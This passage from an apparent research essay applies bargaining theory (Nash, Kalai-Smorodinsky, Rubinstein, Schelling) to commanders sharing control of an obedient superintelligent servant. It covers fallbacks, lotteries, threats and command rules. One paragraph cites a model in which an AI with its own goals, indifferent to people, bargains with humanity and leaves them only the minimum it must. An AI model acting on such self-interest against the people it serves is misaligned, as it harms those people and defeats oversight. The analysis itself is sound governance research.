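A superintelligence could do far worse than fund a bad experiment. Suppose the worst it could do to the commanders is worth −3 to A and −1 to B, and it is instructed to do this if they never agree. A then gets only 0.246 of the resources under Nash's solution and 0.464 under Kalai-Smorodinsky. This fallback favours the commander with less to lose, and the result depends on atrocities that neither wants.

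If we count only outcomes on the frontier, each commander's lowest utility in the running example is 0, the same as with an idle servant. But the servant cannot always give both commanders 0 at once. If the planet must be either left untouched or settled, each option is best for one commander and worst for the other.

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, looks for a default in another case without actual negotiations. He studies agents in distant parts of the universe who cannot communicate but might help each other because each expects similar agents to do the same. One default he suggests is the most an agent can secure for itself if the others make the Pareto-optimal compromise among themselves that is worst for it. This rules out fallbacks chosen only to hurt someone else.

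Unlike moral theories, commanders who fail to agree face a real outcome, which the servant's instructions determine once it is running. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt can adjust the disagreement point until the advice looks right, but commanders may have to live with the fallback, so it has to be something the servant can do. Commanders also have nothing that corresponds to credences. Someone who is 80% confident in a theory has a reason to give it an 80% chance in a lottery, but rival commanders would need some other source for the odds. Finally, commanders could lobby the person who chooses the disagreement point, which moral theories cannot do.

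Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded in 2019 that the bargaining approach was worse than at least one version of its main rival. The published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), leaves open which is better.

### A lottery for command or a fixed share

One of the 2019 objections concerns lotteries. Many people who are unsure which of two charities is better want to split their money between them. If each theory's utility is proportional to the money its charity gets, a split can be optimal under Nash's solution, but a suitably weighted coin toss for the whole sum is then equally good. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their money would be just as happy to toss the coin.

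Commanders have a stronger reason to care about the difference, because one of them may be risk-averse. In the running example, a fair coin toss for sole command gives (0.5, 0.5), and a fixed half of the resources for each gives (0.5, 0.707). A values the two equally as outcomes, but it should prefer the coin toss as a fallback. If the fallback is equal shares, A can't get more than half, because that split is already on the Pareto frontier. The coin toss would leave B worse off, which raises A's share of the resources to 0.631 under Nash's solution and 0.630 under Kalai-Smorodinsky.

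The odds strongly affect what each commander gets. If A has an 80% chance of sole command and B has a 20% chance, the disagreement point is (0.8, 0.2), and A gets 0.889 under Nash and 0.888 under Kalai-Smorodinsky. With fixed shares of 80% and 20%, A would get 0.8. No fact determines which odds or shares are right, so under either fallback, whoever writes the instructions must choose them.

A lottery may also need a rule for what the winner does with things it does not care about. As Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note, random dictatorship is well defined only if each dictator has a single favourite outcome, or if the others do not care which of its favourites it picks. If A wanted only the Earth and did not care about any other planet, B's utility from losing the lottery would depend on whether A let B have the rest.

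*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) defends fixed shares for moral theories. Someone with 60% credence in a theory would put a representative of that theory in charge of 60% of the resources. The representatives can trade, as owners do in a market, and if they cannot agree, each spends its own share as it likes. Commanders who had paid for the servant in certain proportions might find this natural. But a market depends on a legal system that protects property, and here only the servant's instructions would protect each commander's share.

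Those instructions would have to restrict what the commanders do with their shares. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a donor torn between a theory on which it is good to create happy people and a theory on which it is wrong to create anyone. If a representative of each theory spends half the money, one pays for fertility treatment and the other for contraception, and the effects cancel out. Both would rather pay for mosquito nets against malaria. On the paper's scales, spending the halves separately is worth 0 to both theories and the nets are worth 3 to both, so Nash's solution puts all the money into nets. Two commanders with half a superintelligence each could cancel out each other's work on a much larger scale.

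With three commanders, fixed shares create another difficulty. In one of Treutlein's examples, three agents get 5, 5 and 15 if each uses what it controls for its own ends. A deal between all three could give them 6, 6 and 17, but the first two can get 8 each by cooperating only with each other, which leaves the third with 5. No deal can give the first two 8 each and the third 15, so every agreement that respects the fixed shares gives somebody a reason to leave it.

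For decisions that can't be divided the way resources can, Kaczmarek and colleagues use a lottery between the theories as the fallback if their representatives don't agree. In their example, a flood threatens 10 giraffes in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another. The first theory counts all the animals equally, and the second counts a canary as a quarter of a giraffe. Blocking the first shaft saves the giraffes, which is worth 10 on both theories. Blocking the second saves the canaries, which is worth 20 on the first theory and 5 on the second. Blocking neither saves 6 giraffes and 12 canaries, which is worth 18 and 9. A fair lottery between the two theories' favourite options is worth 15 and 7.5 on average, so both representatives prefer to agree in advance to block neither.

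The lottery is harder to defend when someone has to run it. In the paper's trolley case, a person with 10% credence in a theory that favours killing one man to save two would have a 10% chance of having to kill him. One of the three authors finds such randomising plausible, and another finds it wildly unattractive. They therefore offer a second version, in which the person takes the option with the highest probability. That may suit one person making a decision, but with two commanders it would turn a 51% chance of sole command into certainty, and the other commander would lose its 49% chance entirely.

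### How much the fallback matters

The table shows A's share of the resources in the running example. B gets the rest.

| What the servant does if the commanders never agree | Disagreement point (A, B) | A's share under Nash | A's share under Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays idle | 0, 0 | 0.667 | 0.618 |
| Continues orders that give each 30% | 0.3, 0.548 | 0.511 | 0.510 |
| Restores holdings of 4% for A and 1% for B | 0.04, 0.1 | 0.640 | 0.608 |
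| Tosses a fair coin for command | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.631 | 0.630 |
| Draws lots, 80% for A | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.889 | 0.888 |
| Draws lots, 20% for A | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.281 | 0.281 |
| Gives each a fixed half | 0.5, 0.707 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Does its worst to both | −3, −1 | 0.246 | 0.464 |

In most of these rows, the choice between Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky hardly matters. It changes A's share by about 0.05 if the servant stays idle and by at most 0.001 in the lotteries. Changing the lottery's odds from 20% to 80% changes A's share by about 0.6. Commanders who expect a lottery should focus on the odds and accept whichever solution the other side prefers.

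The two solutions give nearly the same result in the lotteries because little is left to bargain over. When the fallback is a fair coin toss, A's share can only be between 0.5 and 0.75, since any other division would be worse than the coin toss for one commander. The Pareto frontier is almost straight over this short stretch, so the remaining problem is nearly a triangle, and the two solutions coincide on a triangle.

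A terrible fallback leaves the whole frontier open, and the solutions then differ by more than a fifth of all resources. The commanders can therefore ignore the choice between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions only when the fallback is already fairly good for both of them.

### Midpoint domination

A property called midpoint domination provides a theoretical argument for giving the lottery a special role. A bargaining solution satisfies it if every bargainer gets at least its expected utility from a fair lottery over who takes charge, where the winner must still leave the others their disagreement utilities. In the running example with an idle servant, the outcome is (1, 0) if A wins and (0, 1) if B wins, so the midpoint is (0.5, 0.5). The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both give each commander more than 0.5.

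de Clippel (2004), in *An Axiomatization of the Nash Bargaining Solution*, considers the midpoint a natural reference point for bargainers of equal ability. On his account, the only reason to depart from random dictatorship is that it is inefficient. A commander who is offered less than the coin toss is worth could ask to toss the coin instead, and it would be hard to explain why an equal partner should accept less.

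The economist Hervé Moulin proved in 1983 that Nash's solution is the only one that always picks a single outcome and satisfies both midpoint domination and independence of irrelevant alternatives. Midpoint domination can therefore replace the three axioms that Nash used alongside independence of irrelevant alternatives.

De Clippel also replaces the independence axiom. His alternative requires the agreement to stay the same if the disagreement point moves part of the way towards it. Suppose the servant's fallback improves from idleness to the point halfway to the expected deal. Nash's solution still gives A 0.667 of the resources. Under Kalai-Smorodinsky, moving the fallback halfway to that solution's own deal raises A's share from 0.618 to 0.640. Commanders who use Nash's solution can therefore carry out part of a deal early, by moving the fallback towards it, without renegotiating the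 rest.

However, midpoint domination does not decide between the two solutions. *Randomized dictatorship and the Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solution* (2014) derives Kalai-Smorodinsky from midpoint domination, Pareto optimality, monotonicity and one other axiom. In *Axiomatic bargaining theory*, Karos and Rachmilevitch (2025) count midpoint domination among five "classical and uncontroversial" axioms that lead to yet another solution, which gives each player its midpoint and then divides the rest equally. *Nash implementation and the bargaining problem* describes a solution that contains every Pareto-optimal outcome at least as good as the midpoint for everyone. In the running example, this would allow A any share between 0.5 and 0.75.

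Another approach repeats the lottery. The discrete Raiffa solution, which de Clippel describes, takes the midpoint as a new disagreement point, finds the midpoint of what remains, and continues until it reaches the frontier. In the running example, the first two midpoints are (0.5, 0.5) and (0.625, 0.604), and A ends up with about 0.630 of the resources.

This is a reason to treat the coin toss as a minimum that any deal should exceed, but the commanders can do that without writing an actual lottery into the servant. In the running example, both solutions already exceed that minimum when the servant would stay idle without a deal.

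The midpoint also depends on the disagreement point, so we can't use it to decide which disagreement point is right. If the servant would give A a fifth of the resources without a deal, B would have to leave A that fifth even if B were in charge, and the midpoint would rise to 0.6 for A and fall to 0.447 for B.

In some cases, Nash's solution fails the test. In one of de Clippel's examples, the best outcome for B is (1, 1), the best for A is (2, 0), and the fallback is (0, 0). Nash's solution is (1, 1), which gives A only 1, while a coin toss between the two favourites would give A 1.5 on average. Kalai-Smorodinsky gives A 1.33, which is also less than the coin toss. De Clippel's theorem excludes such cases by assuming that, above the disagreement point, one player can always gain at some cost to the other. But they could easily arise between commanders, for example if A also likes B's favourite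 future fairly well but A's own favourite is worthless to B. A would then want the servant's instructions to require the lottery if they never agreed, and B would want the servant to stay idle.

### Bargaining over the fallback

If the commanders could choose a fallback from the table, A would choose the 80:20 lottery. B would choose the 20:80 lottery or, if the commanders used Nash's solution, the instruction to do the worst to both, because A would lose more from that than B would.

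Suppose the commanders bargain over the fallback, and both can work out which deal each fallback would lead to. If they choose a fixed division of all the resources as the fallback, the deal will be that same division. They can therefore reach any point on the Pareto frontier by choosing the right fallback. So bargaining over the fallback is the same problem as bargaining over the resources, and it needs a disagreement point of its own.

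If the servant stays idle until the commanders settle on a fallback, Nash's solution gives A 0.667 of the resources, as before. The commanders would write that share into the instructions and have nothing left to bargain over. If a coin toss for command instead ends the dispute over the fallback, A gets 0.631.

Adding another round of talks to decide what happens if the talks over the fallback fail would not help. Whatever the commanders agree on in the first round is already efficient, so they have no reason to change it later. The result depends only on the fallback for the first round, which nobody has bargained over.

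Greaves and Cotton-Barratt avoid this regress because a philosopher can stipulate a disagreement point and see whether the resulting advice is good. Some bargaining solutions also avoid it by deriving a reference point from the feasible set. But if the commanders use the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, the regress has to stop at something that happens without their agreement.

If the servant is already running and its instructions can be changed only by an order from both commanders, those instructions are the final fallback. They apply until the commanders agree on a new fallback, even during talks about replacing them. If the instructions contain the 80:20 lottery, A will refuse to replace it with a fair coin, because A would lose about a quarter of all resources. B could offer something in return, but then they would be bargaining over the outcome again, with the 80:20 lottery as the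 fallback.

Once the servant is running, the commanders must therefore take its fallback as given, whether somebody chose it or it resulted from an oversight. If the engineers never thought about deadlock, the servant might wait for a joint order, or it might keep following the last one. If the last joint orders gave each commander 30% of all resources, the choice between waiting and continuing changes A's share under Nash's solution by more than 15% of the total.

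## Can a commander threaten anyone if only the servant can carry out the threat?

Neither commander can rewrite the fallback alone. In ordinary disputes, people can also change what happens if talks fail by threatening the other side, which gives it more to lose by refusing. A commander would need the servant to carry out a threat, since nothing else can do serious harm, but the servant also obeys the commander being threatened.

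### Nash's model of threats

Nash's 1950 paper takes the disagreement point as given. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extends the theory to situations in which each side can choose how much pressure to put on the other. The model has two stages:

1. Each side independently commits itself to a threat, meaning something it will do if they fail to agree. Together, the two threats fix the disagreement point.
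2. The two sides bargain from this disagreement point. If they agree, they drop both threats. If they don't, each side has to carry out its own.

In the second stage, both sides state their demands simultaneously. If the demands are compatible, each side gets what it asked for. Otherwise the talks fail. This game has many equilibria, because when two demands exactly use up what is available, neither side has a reason to change its own. *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), the record of a Nobel seminar, explains that Nash chose among them by supposing that the two sides are slightly unsure which demands are compatible, then letting this uncertainty shrink to zero. The only equilibrium robust to this uncertainty is the one with the largest product of gains, so the second stage leads to the Nash solution. Both sides can foresee this, so in the first stage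 they choose their threats for the effect on the final bargain.

The arithmetic is simplest with transferable utility, which means that the commanders can pass utility to each other one for one, like money. Suppose they have a pie worth 1 to divide. Nash's solution gives each commander its disagreement utility plus half of what an agreement adds, which works out as:

A's share = 1/2 + (d_A − d_B)/2

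Without threats, the disagreement point is (0, 0) and each commander gets 0.5. Now suppose A can threaten something that would cost A 0.1 and B 0.6. The disagreement point becomes (−0.1, −0.6), so an agreement adds 1.7 in total. Half of that is 0.85, which leaves A with 0.75 and B with 0.25. If B has the same threat against A, and the costs add up when both commanders carry out their threats, there are four possibilities:

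| Who threatens | Disagreement point (A, B) | Agreed split (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Only A | −0.1, −0.6 | 0.75, 0.25 |
| Only B | −0.6, −0.1 | 0.25, 0.75 |
| Both | −0.7, −0.7 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Each commander gains 0.25 by threatening, whatever the other does, so both threaten and divide the pie as if neither had. But a breakdown would now leave each of them with −0.7 instead of 0. In Nash's model this does them no harm, because his bargainers always agree. If the talks instead had a 5% chance of failing, the threats would lower each commander's expected utility from 0.475 to 0.44. With a superintelligence as the weapon, failure could be far worse than −0.7. At −100 each, even a 1% chance of failure would lower each commander's expected utility by as much as the whole pie is worth.

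A threat can also backfire. In the record by Kuhn and colleagues, John Harsanyi recalls a rule he derived from Nash's theory. A threat strengthens the threatener only if it increases the opponent's loss from conflict by a larger percentage than the threatener's own. Without threats, each commander loses its half of the pie if they fail to agree. A's threat increases this loss by 20% for A and by 120% for B, so it helps A. If the threat would instead take 0.3 from A and 0.2 from B, A's share would fall to 0.45.

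In the running example, threats affect the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions differently. Suppose A can threaten a disaster worth −1 to A and −10 to B. The table also shows what happens if B can threaten a disaster worth −10 to A and −1 to B.

| Who threatens | Disagreement point (A, B) | A's share under Nash | A's share under Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0, 0 | 0.667 | 0.618 |
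| Only A | −1, −10 | 0.990 | 0.881 |
| Only B | −10, −1 | 0 | 0.253 |
| Both | −11, −11 | 0.740 | 0.618 |

If only A threatens, B keeps 1% of the resources under Nash and 12% under Kalai-Smorodinsky. Measured from the disaster, getting all the resources instead of none raises B's gain only from 10 to 11 but doubles A's from 1 to 2. The product of their gains, which Nash maximises, is therefore largest when A gets nearly everything. Kalai-Smorodinsky gives each commander the same fraction of its largest possible gain, so B keeps more, but A still gains 0.263 from its threat.

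When both commanders make threats, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution returns to the original split but the Nash solution does not. Harsanyi's rule explains why. At the original Nash bargain, A would lose 0.667 and B 0.577 if bargaining failed. The threats add 11 to each loss, which makes A's 17.5 times as large and B's about 20 times as large, so they favour A. If both threats kept growing equally, A's share would approach the three quarters it gets under the utilitarian rule. B should therefore fear an arms race under Nash's solution even if it can match every threat A makes.

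### Who makes the threatener follow through?

Once the talks have failed, A would lose 0.1 and gain nothing by carrying out its threat in the pie example, so it would rather not. If B knows this, B may have no reason to give in.

Nash dealt with the problem by assumption. He supposed that the two sides can enforce the plan they agree on, and said that something must compel the threatener to carry out its threat, because doing so "will not be something A would want to do, just of itself". At the seminar that Kuhn and colleagues recorded, Eric van Damme says that the model relies on an umpire who enforces both contracts and commitments.

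Without an umpire, A would abandon the threat after a breakdown. The threat therefore fails a test that Reinhard Selten later proposed for strategies in general, which requires a strategy to still be the best choice at every point in the game where a player might have to use it. B can then bargain as if the threat did not exist, and the split goes back to 0.5 each.

Abreu and Pearce (2007) later relaxed the assumption in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*. They study two sides that affect each other while they negotiate, as two countries do when each pollutes the other's air before they sign a treaty. In every period, each side makes a demand and chooses an action that immediately affects both sides' payoffs. At any time, they can sign an enforceable contract that settles everything from then on.

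There is also a small chance that either side is a stubborn type, which follows a fixed plan whether or not the plan benefits it. A rational bargainer can imitate such a type, and then each side waits for the other to give in. As the chance of real stubbornness approaches zero, each side can secure almost what it would get in Nash's model of threats. To do so, it demands that amount in every period, accepts nothing less, and meanwhile takes the action Nash's theory recommends as a threat. In the pie example, A would demand 0.75 and keep harming both sides until B gave in. A could stop at any time, but B would then learn that A was only pretending to be stubborn.

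*A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) says that enforcing threats is "much less problematic" in a game of this kind than in Nash's original one. The threatener does harm while a deal is still available, which gives the other side a reason to sign, so it doesn't have to hurt itself by carrying out a threat after all hope of a deal has gone.

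The 2007 model still requires someone to enforce contracts. Without enforceable contracts, almost any division can persist in games like this, even when the players care about their reputations. The servant could probably enforce them, since it would carry out whatever the commanders had agreed. The model also requires each side to have its own means of hurting the other during the talks, as the polluting countries do with their factories. A commander's only means are the orders that the command rule lets it give alone.

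If that is nothing, the commanders can only wait. Abreu and Pearce describe earlier work on this simpler case, in which two sides bargain over a fixed surplus and can do nothing to each other in the meantime. As the chance that a side is stubborn approaches zero, the sides get Nash's solution with a disagreement point of zero. So A would not get 0.75 of the pie through a reputation for stubbornness unless A could also do harm.

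### What each command rule allows

In Nash's model, the umpire only holds the players to their word, and the players do the harm themselves. The servant would both hold the commanders to their word and do the harm, so the command rule determines which threats are possible.

If the servant obeys only joint orders, A cannot have it harm B unless B gives the same order, which B has no reason to do. A can't register a conditional threat either, because "harm B if B rejects my offer" is also an order and needs B's agreement. A alone can only refuse to give joint orders. The servant then follows the fallback in its instructions, which neither commander can make worse for the other.

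Suppose instead that the servant carries out any order unless the other commander vetoes it. B would veto an attack on itself, so the result should be the same as under joint orders, provided B hears of the order, understands it and answers in time. A fast servant might finish before anyone on B's side had read the message, and A could choose a moment when B was out of contact. A could also propose an innocent-looking project whose harm to B only an expert would notice. To prevent this, the charter would have to impose a waiting period and require the servant to explain to each commander how an order would affect that commander. It would also have to rule out vetoing a veto. The latest-word rule has a similar weakness, since B cannot countermand an attack that is already over.

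If the servant obeys the first order it receives and ignores later orders that conflict with it, whichever commander gives an order first prevails. The closest parallel is a thought experiment in *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956), set in an imaginary culture where everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. A buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house uses these words to offer $16,000. The seller can then only accept or refuse, and accepts, unless the seller has already used the same words to commit to a higher price.

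The first commander to speak would be in an even stronger position than the buyer, because it would not need the other commander's consent. It could order the servant to give it everything, so it would gain nothing from a threat. If each commander had an equal chance of speaking first, the rule would amount to a fair coin toss for sole command. A faster connection would improve a commander's odds. If the commanders negotiated before the servant started up, this lottery would be their fallback.

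A charter that lets each commander register a binding threat comes closest to Nash's 1953 model. The servant holds both commanders to their threats and carries them out. In the pie example, A's share depends only on the difference between the two disagreement utilities, so each commander would look for the threat that shifts this difference furthest in its own favour, however terrible the threat. The servant could presumably devise threats that would cause losses much greater than 0.6.

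Such a charter would also have to say whether a threat can include terms. Nash's threats have no terms and simply take effect if the two sides fail to agree, so any agreement cancels them. An ultimatum such as "harm B unless B accepts 5%" commits A to a demand as well as a punishment. With ultimatums, the commander who registers first has the same advantage as Schelling's buyer. If both register at the same time and their demands conflict, neither can give way, and the servant would carry out both punishments. Schelling describes the same danger for people who bargain by letter. Each may sign a binding offer before the other's arrives, and then they can't make a deal.

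The charter must also say who can cancel a registered threat. If A can cancel its own, B can let the talks fail and expect A to cancel, because carrying out the threat would lower A's payoff by 0.1 and gain it nothing. The threat could still work if the harm built up gradually, since A might then gain a reputation for stubbornness, as in Abreu and Pearce's model. If cancelling takes both commanders, A can refuse to cancel until B accepts its terms. Holding out hurts B six times as much as it hurts A, so the threat is about as strong as Nash's model implies. If nobody can cancel, the threat is just as strong, but the servant will carry it out even if the talks failed because of a misunderstanding.

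People who make commitments face a similar problem with cancellation. Schelling's buyer could bet a third party $5,000 that he will not pay more than $16,000 for the house. But the seller could offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. Nobody could bribe an obedient servant, so whether a threat stands would depend entirely on the cancellation rule.

Majority command is the same as joint command when there are two commanders. With three, any two can use the servant against the third. Suppose A, B and C divide a pie of 1 equally. A and B can do better by taking half each and leaving C with nothing. C can then offer B 0.6 to change sides, and A can respond with a better offer to one of them. No division is stable, because a pair can gain by leaving out the third commander unless the pair already has a combined share of at least 1. For all three pairs to have that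 much, their combined shares would have to add up to at least 3. But each commander belongs to two pairs, so they always add up to 2.

Ray and Vohra (2024), in *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats*, treat what a coalition could achieve alone as a constraint on the agreement instead of as a disagreement point. They find that when the sets of possible payoffs are convex, the only threat to consider from each coalition is the ordinary Nash solution for its members. In the pie example, each pair would split everything evenly. If an agreement must not leave both members of any pair with less than half, two commanders must get half each and the third gets nothing.

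C could lose more than its share of the pie, because A and B can order the servant to do anything to C. They could threaten C with a payoff of −10 unless it also hands over whatever it owned before the servant existed. Under joint command, C could block any such order, however weak its position was otherwise. Under majority command, C can only hope that A or B will prefer it as a partner, and once A and B have paired up, they have good reason to rule that out quickly. Unless the charter forbids it, they could end majority rule by ordering the servant to stop counting C as a commander and to take only joint orders from the two of them.

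### Does joint command really leave only refusal?

The case for joint orders rests on three premises: only the servant can do serious harm, the servant does harm only on a joint order, and no commander will join in an order that exposes that commander to harm.

The first is part of the definition of a decisive force, though in practice a commander might still be able to sabotage the servant or delay its work.

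The second premise ignores harm that comes from doing nothing. Suppose B's people get their water from systems that the servant runs, and the servant switches everything off unless both commanders renew its orders. If the shutdown would be worth −1 to A and −10 to B, the disagreement point is (−1, −10). Nash's solution then gives A 0.990 of the resources, the same as if A had threatened an attack, even though A has only refused to renew the orders. A joint rule prevents either commander from adding new harm to the fallback, but it does not help if the fallback is already terrible for one of them. The servant's instructions would also have to require it to keep essential services running during a deadlock.

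A could create such a fallback through ordinary joint orders. It might propose that the servant replace B's old water system with a better one that both commanders must regularly renew. B would be better off while they cooperated but much weaker if they stopped. A careful B would insist that the new system run without renewal.

A commander can also gain by committing in advance to refuse. If A could bind itself to refuse anything below 95% of the resources, B would have to choose between nothing and 5%, which is worth 0.224 to B. The disagreement point would still be (0, 0), but the bargain would be far from either solution. Nash's theory excludes this. According to van Damme's account, one of the axioms that Nash added for threats is that a player cannot gain by eliminating some of its own strategies. Schelling argues that in bargaining "weakness is often strength", because someone who cannot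 concede forces the other side to. The two claims are compatible because Nash's players can bind themselves to threats but not to demands.

A might try to bind itself to a demand by giving the servant an order such as "ignore my consent to any deal below 0.95." It would be a mistake to let each commander give such orders alone on the grounds that they seem to concern only its own consent, because both commanders would then race to register their demands. Under a strict joint rule, B can block the order. It would be safer still if the servant always accepted a commander's latest decision about its own consent, so that neither commander could bind itself even with the other's approval.

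A could also try to bind itself without the servant. Schelling mentions a buyer whose board has authorised him to pay $16,000 and will not meet again for months. A commander that is a large institution could give its representative a similar mandate. If B believes the mandate is real, B should give in, but B may have an equally rigid mandate. The servant would then stay idle, although both commanders would prefer almost any deal.

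Better information may not protect B. *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes an argument that the side that is worse at predicting the other can have the advantage, because its opponent can verify its commitments. If B could ask the servant whether A would ever back down, but A could not ask the same about B, B would learn that A's commitment was genuine and would have to yield, while A would never get equally good evidence about B.

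The third premise faces the most serious objection. Even if no commander would order an attack on itself today, the two might jointly authorise a system of threats in advance, which would give the servant valid joint orders to carry them out later. States have accepted similar arrangements in mutual deterrence, and companies often do so in contracts with heavy penalties.

However, two well-informed commanders would have little reason to authorise a system of threats. The deal without threats is already on the Pareto frontier, so adding threats cannot make both better off. If only A would gain, B will refuse to authorise them. A could offer to compensate B, but with transferable utility A's gain equals B's loss, so the compensation would use up the whole gain. If the threats cancel out, the commanders reach the same deal as they would without them, but face a worse outcome if the talks fail.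 Contract penalties usually serve to stop people from breaking an agreement, and commanders do not need them for this if the servant carries out what they agreed.

The argument assumes that the commanders agree about the threats' likely results. Suppose in the pie example each commander believes it has a 70% chance of finding a threat that the other cannot match, which would give it 0.75 of the pie, and a 30% chance of ending up with 0.25. Each then expects 0.6 and prefers the threat system to an even split, although their expectations add up to 1.2, more than the whole pie. They could jointly ask the servant for a better estimate, but an optimistic commander might not see the need.

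If the commanders feared decades of deadlock, they might also want a terrible fallback as a deadline. A joint order to do something awful to both of them if they hadn't settled within a year would give them a strong reason to settle. But a fallback that seems equally bad for both could still favor one of them. In the running example, a fallback of −11 for each commander would raise A's share under Nash's solution from 0.667 to 0.740. B should accept this fallback only if they had already agreed to use Kalai-Smorodinsky, under which A's share would stay at 0.618.

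Threats are probably most likely to return through delegation. Commanders who disagree about every detail would soon tire of signing every order together, and they might give each other sole control of part of what the servant does. Each could then use its own part against the other without the other's signature. They would be like Abreu and Pearce's bargainers, who can hurt each other for as long as the talks last.

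A clause against using one commander's part to harm the other would help, but the servant would need a definition of harm. Attacking B's cities would clearly count, but buying up all the materials B needed, or spending A's own resources on undoing B's projects, might not. A could threaten to do anything the definition left out. If the definition included everything B disliked, A would need B's permission for almost every order, which would return them to joint command.

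## What bargaining power remains outside the servant?

Under joint command, neither commander can have the servant hurt the other, so the servant gives each of them only the power to refuse. But the commanders still have money, staff, knowledge and different life expectancies. A commander may be able to:

- wait longer than the other for an agreement;
- withhold something useful, such as its consent, its money or a secret;
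- damage the servant, or the power plants and data centres it runs on;
- try to seize sole command;
- bargain before the servant is finished, while money and armies still count.

Waiting and withholding are possible even if nothing can resist the servant. Sabotage and seizure require a weakness, such as a power line to cut or an engineer to bribe. A servant with such a weakness is not strictly a decisive force, but any real system would probably have some weakness, at least in its early days.

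### Waiting

Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, showed how patience alone can determine a bargain. In the game of alternating offers, each proposer offers just enough that the other gains nothing by refusing. If the players differ in patience, let p be A's share of the pie when A proposes, and q be B's share when B proposes. Then

1 − p = δ_B × q and 1 − q = δ_A × p

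where δ_A and δ_B are the fractions of a share's value that remain after one round of delay. Solving the two equations gives

p = (1 − δ_B) / (1 − δ_A × δ_B)

This is the only division that passes Selten's test for credible threats. As offers become frequent, the advantage of proposing first disappears, and A's share approaches its bargaining weight, which is B's discount rate divided by the sum of both rates. If A discounts the future at 1% a year and B at 3%, A gets 3/(1 + 3), or 75%. Even with one offer a year, A would get 75.4% if it proposed first and 74.6% if B did.

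Only the ratio of the rates matters. Rates of 0.01% and 0.03% also give A 75%, so a commander who plans for centuries still does badly against one who plans for millennia. If neither minded waiting, the formula would have no answer. Binmore and colleagues quote the economist Cross, who said in 1969 that if it did not matter when the parties agreed, it would not matter whether they agreed.

A superintelligence could change what makes people impatient. Suppose 2 points of B's 3% discount rate come from a 2% yearly risk that B will die before enjoying its share. Suppose also that a successor would take over the talks, so A would lose nothing by B's death. If the servant can remove this risk, both commanders discount at 1% and divide the pie equally. The resources may also shrink while the commanders argue, which raises both rates if both lose in proportion. But if the losses fall only on things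 A cares about, such as wild species on a planet it wants to protect, only A's rate rises.

| Situation | A's yearly rate | B's yearly rate | A's share of the pie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rates | 1% | 3% | 75% |
| The servant removes B's risk of death | 1% | 1% | 50% |
| All resources shrink by 2% a year | 3% | 5% | 62.5% |
| Only what A wants shrinks, by 5% a year | 6% | 3% | 33% |

Under a joint rule, A can refuse to sign the order that would prolong B's life. A would give up a quarter of the pie by signing before reaching a settlement, so A has a strong and ugly reason to wait. B should insist that the servant's standing instructions include medical care for both commanders during a deadlock.

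Delay sometimes costs a commander a fixed amount per round, whatever its share, as it might if an institution had to pay for guards and negotiators. Rubinstein found that a small difference in these costs can give one side all or nearly all of the pie. Suppose each round costs A 0.01 of the pie and B 0.02. Whenever A proposes, it can keep 0.02 more than it would get in the next round, because B would give up that much to avoid the delay. Whenever B proposes, it can take back only 0.01. Each pair of rounds therefore moves the division 0.01 towards A, and since the talks have no last round, A ends up with the whole pie if it proposes first and with 0.99 if B does. If the costs are equal, many divisions are possible. Binmore and colleagues note that if these equal costs are also no more than a third of the pie, some equilibria involve delay even though both players are rational and fully informed.

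The result for discounting also depends on how finely the players can divide the pie. If they can divide a dollar only into whole cents, and both keep more than 99% of a share's value after each round, any division can be an equilibrium. Binmore and colleagues think this is rarely a problem, because people usually notice small differences in money more readily than small differences in delay. It could be a problem for commanders who exchange offers every day. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a day's delay reduces a share's value by less than 0.003%, so the result would hold only if they could bargain over amounts far smaller than a percentage point.

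Very unequal patience leads to a lopsided bargain. If A is a foundation that discounts at 0.03% a year and B is a ruler who discounts at 3%, A's bargaining weight is 0.99, and in the running example A gets 99.5% of the resources. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, works out what happens as one side's weight approaches 1, though the parties in that model are humanity and an AI with its own goals, not two commanders of an obedient system. If the AI does not care about people, their payoff falls to the higher of what they would get without an agreement and the least the AI must give them to keep them doing work it needs.

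The same arithmetic applies to an asymmetric bargain between commanders. A needs only B's agreement, so as A's bargaining weight approaches 1, B keeps only its disagreement utility. B therefore gets nothing if the servant would stay idle without a deal, but keeps at least the 1% of resources it held in the old world if the servant would restore them. A commander who expects the other to be much more patient should fight hardest over what the servant does if they fail to agree.

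### Withholding consent or knowledge

A commander who refuses to sign must decide how far to push. *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020) models two bargainers who each choose how tough to be. Toughness brings a larger share of the pie but makes a breakdown more likely, and a breakdown leaves both with nothing. In the simplest example, each bargainer's share is their own toughness divided by the total, and the chance of a breakdown is the total divided by 12. Each chooses a toughness of 3. They split the pie equally if they agree, but the talks fail half the time, so each expects only a quarter of it.

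The 50% risk of failure comes from the numbers in the example, and Rasmusen shows that other assumptions can make it arbitrarily small. The equal split is more robust, because a player with a larger share loses more if the talks collapse and so has less reason to be tough than the other player. This should restrain a commander who is already doing well. However, Rasmusen's model does not explain why toughness works, and a more risk-averse player still gets less.

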